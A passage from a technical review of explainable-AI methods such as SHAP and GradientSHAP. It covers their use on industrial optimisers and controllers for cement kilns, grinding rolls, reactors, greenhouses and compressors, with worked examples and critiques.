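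Fayaz and colleagues also compared each recommendation with the closest past operating point and found similarities of over 98%. This shows that the recommended settings are realistic for the plant. It is less useful for confirming the lower NOx, because one of the 277,079 minutes may combine similar settings with low NOx even if most minutes with those settings had more. As with the valve in the previous section, finding rows with certain settings is different from imposing them.

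The estimated annual benefit is a 290-tonne reduction in NOx and a saving of about $58,000 on ammonia. The plant makes 2.35 million tonnes of clinker a year, so the saving is about 2.5 cents per tonne. The estimate applies the 34% reduction to every minute with NOx at or below 500 ppm, although the software achieved little when NOx was already low.

The recommended changes here are small, so it would be fairly easy to run a trial that alternates between the usual and the recommended settings. Such a trial would also have suited the ferronickel kiln.

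### An optimiser for grinding rolls

A high-pressure grinding roll crushes ore between two rollers that turn in opposite directions. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain an optimiser that recommends the pressure and roller speed for such a machine. Some of the team work for Weir, a mining equipment company.

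The optimiser's inputs are the particle sizes in the incoming ore, described by 20 numbers, and targets for throughput and product fineness. It uses a physics-based model of crushing, with some parameters fitted to data, to predict what each combination of pressure and speed would produce. It then chooses the combination that minimises a loss:

$$L=w_1(\text{throughput}-\text{target})^2+w_2(\text{fineness}-\text{target})^2,$$

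where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ reflect the importance of each target.

An operator who sees a new recommendation wants to know why it differs from the last one. Darm and colleagues therefore divide the change in each recommended setting among the inputs that changed. They use the earlier situation as the baseline, so the attributions add up to the difference between the old and new recommendations.

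### How the best setting moves when an input changes

KernelSHAP could produce these attributions, but it would have to rerun the optimiser for every combination of old and new inputs that it samples. Implicit differentiation gives the effect of a small input change on the best setting without a new search.

Take one setting $p$ and one input $s$. At the best setting $p^*$, the slope of the loss with respect to $p$ is zero, because otherwise a small move would reduce the loss. If $s$ changes slightly, the slope at the old setting is no longer zero, and $p^*$ has to move until it is:

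$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial p^2}\,dp^*+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial p\,\partial s}\,ds=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{dp^*}{ds}=-\frac{\partial^2L/\partial p\,\partial s}{\partial^2L/\partial p^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the input changes the slope of the loss, and the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves. With two settings, the denominator becomes a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives, and the software multiplies by its inverse.

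Suppose a simpler machine's throughput is its speed $p$ times an ore factor $h$, and the target is $T$. The loss is $(ph-T)^2$ and the best speed is $p^*=T/h$. At the best speed, the second derivatives are $2h^2$ for the speed alone, $-2h$ for speed and target, and $2hp^*$ for speed and ore factor. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial T}=\frac1h,\qquad \frac{\partial p^*}{\partial h}=-\frac{p^*}{h}.$$

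With a target of 100 and an ore factor of 4, the best speed is 25. The formula adds 0.25 to the speed for each extra unit of target, and a target of 101 does require a speed of 25.25.

### From slopes to attributions

If the target rises from 100 to 120 and the ore factor from 4 to 5, the best speed falls from 25 to 24. Multiplying each input's change by its starting slope gives +5 for the target and −6.25 for the ore, a total of −1.25 instead of −1. The total is wrong because the slopes change as the inputs change.

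GradientSHAP corrects this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the old inputs to the new ones:

$$\phi_i=(s_i^{\text{new}}-s_i^{\text{old}})\times\text{average of }\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial s_i}\text{ along the line}.$$

| Method | Target | Ore factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slopes only | +5.00 | −6.25 | −1.25 |
| GradientSHAP | +4.46 | −5.46 | −1.00 |
| Shapley's formula | +4.50 | −5.50 | −1.00 |

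Here, slopes at two points, a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the line, are enough to get the GradientSHAP values correct to two decimal places. Using more points doesn't remove the small difference from Shapley's formula, because that formula switches each input from its old value to its new one in a single step, while GradientSHAP moves all the inputs together along the line.

Moving the inputs together along a straight line keeps the ore sizes physically possible. Each of the 20 numbers is the percentage of ore that passes through a sieve, so the percentage cannot fall as the holes get larger. Suppose 50% of the old ore passes a 10 mm sieve and 52% passes a 12 mm sieve, while the figures for the new, coarser ore are 45% and 47%. KernelSHAP may combine the old 50% with the new 47%, which is impossible. This cannot happen on the straight line, because every point on it describes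 a blend of the two real ores.

### Agreement with KernelSHAP, and the speed advantage

Darm and colleagues compared GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP values on 72 pairs of old and new situations. The correlation between the two methods was above 0.99 for all but one of the single-number inputs, and the average values for the 20 ore sizes were nearly identical. For the ore sizes, the matching averages make it unlikely that one method gave values twice as large as the other, which a high correlation alone would not rule out.

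The exception was the "product target", which the paper describes as independent of pressure. An input with no effect has true attributions of zero, so the correlation would mostly reflect numerical noise. The exception is therefore harmless if "product target" means the throughput target. If it means the fineness target, the description conflicts with the paper's worked example, where that target accounts for most of the change in pressure.

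GradientSHAP gave stable results with two or three points along the line, which took about 8 seconds. KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples took 363 seconds, and the paper's claim of a more than 40-fold speedup is based on that time. But Darm and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needs only about 100 samples for stable results, which took 38 seconds. GradientSHAP is about five times as fast as KernelSHAP with 100 samples.

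The shortcut requires a loss with smooth derivatives and a best setting inside the machine's limits. In the simpler example, if the machine could not run faster than 23, the recommended speed would be 23 both before and after the change. GradientSHAP would still attribute a fall of 1 to the inputs, although the correct explanation is that the machine is at its limit. This restriction matters in practice because the most profitable settings often lie at a limit. Darm and colleagues acknowledge it and plan to extend the method.

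### What three experts thought

A language model, GPT-5, turns the attributions into a short explanation for operators. In one example, the throughput target fell from 280 to 270 tonnes an hour, the fineness target became slightly coarser and so did the incoming ore. The optimiser recommended reducing the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. According to the explanation, the new fineness target accounted for a reduction of about 3.5 bar and the coarser ore for an increase of about 0.5 bar. (Darm and colleagues altered the figures for confidentiality but kept their relationships.)

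Two process engineers and one grinding specialist informally reviewed several explanations. The reviewers found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they looked for the recommendation first and skipped the detailed attributions. They also preferred rounded numbers and percentages of the machine's maximum. One reviewer did not understand the section on SHAP values, so Darm and colleagues removed the raw values from the text.

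This is useful feedback on presentation, but the review did not test whether an explanation helps an operator spot a bad recommendation. That test is important because a fluent explanation could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

### Explaining the software and explaining the machine

The grinding attributions are better supported than the cement ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers entered into an algorithm cause its output. Their argument applies to both cases, but in grinding the operator is asking about the software, so an answer about the software is enough. No hidden confounder can affect that answer, because the optimiser uses only the inputs it receives.

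The attributions do not show that the recommendation is good for the plant. In the simpler example, the optimiser recommended a speed of 24 because it took the ore factor to be 5. If the factor is really 6, the throughput will be 144 instead of the target of 120, but the attributions will be the same and still add up to −1. Checking the recommendation requires comparing predicted and measured throughput, and Darm and colleagues report no throughput measurements from a machine running at the recommended settings.

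In *Modeling of particle sizes for industrial HPGR products*, Chehreh Chelgani, Nasiri and Tohry (2021) trained XGBoost on records from an iron ore plant in Kerman, Iran, to predict the size of the product from high-pressure grinding rolls (HPGR). The working gap between the rollers ranked first by SHAP. In most such machines, the gap results from the pressure, the speed and the ore, so an operator would still have to find out which of them to change.

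### Controllers that act by themselves

Some software applies its settings without waiting for an operator. A model-predictive controller uses a model of the plant to plan a series of moves, makes the first one, then plans again with new measurements. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, explained such a controller on a simulated reactor, where the controller adjusts the coolant temperature to hold the outlet concentration steady.

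When the feed concentration changed, SHAP attributed most of the controller's response to it, some to the outlet concentration and none to the feed temperature. The outlet's attribution later returned to zero, but the feed's did not, because the controller had to keep offsetting the new feed concentration. This is a reasonable explanation of the controller's action because the model predicts the controller's move from the disturbance that caused it. In the Tennessee Eastman examples, a similar correlation was misleading because the model predicted the plant's condition from the valve.

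However, Pathak and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to a neural network trained to imitate the controller, so any error in the imitation could also affect the explanation. A follow-up by Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, warns that an imitation may lose critical information and proposes explaining the controller directly.

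SHAP can also fail to show why a controller changed a setting. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, give the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with a limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling early because it predicts that sunshine will raise the temperature to 28 °C. An explanation based only on current readings would leave out this forecast. If the sunshine forecast is among the inputs, SHAP can attribute the early cooling to it, but still does not identify the 25 °C limit as the reason for acting.

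The paper's own method identifies which limits affect the controller's choice and checks what would happen without the action. It scored 0.48 for the greenhouse, against 0.30 for SHAP, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with explanations prepared by people. Both scores are low, and the experts who separately rated the explanations hardly agreed with each other about accuracy, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

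*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulation of a factory's three air compressors. Air pressure ranked first, usually followed by the forecast of demand for the next five seconds. A second method, based on the slopes of the controller's output, gave mostly the same results. In one version of the controller, SHAP ranked the state of a compressor above the forecast, but the slope-based method did not.

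Bezold and colleagues also computed attributions for a controller trained for only five rounds, and the state of that compressor ranked first. They conclude that attributions are informative only for a well-trained controller. But the ranking may well have been correct for the poorly trained one, and an engineer who saw it would have had a good reason not to install that controller.

In the simulation, the trained controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing one on one representative day of recorded demand. The saving on the real compressors is still unknown.
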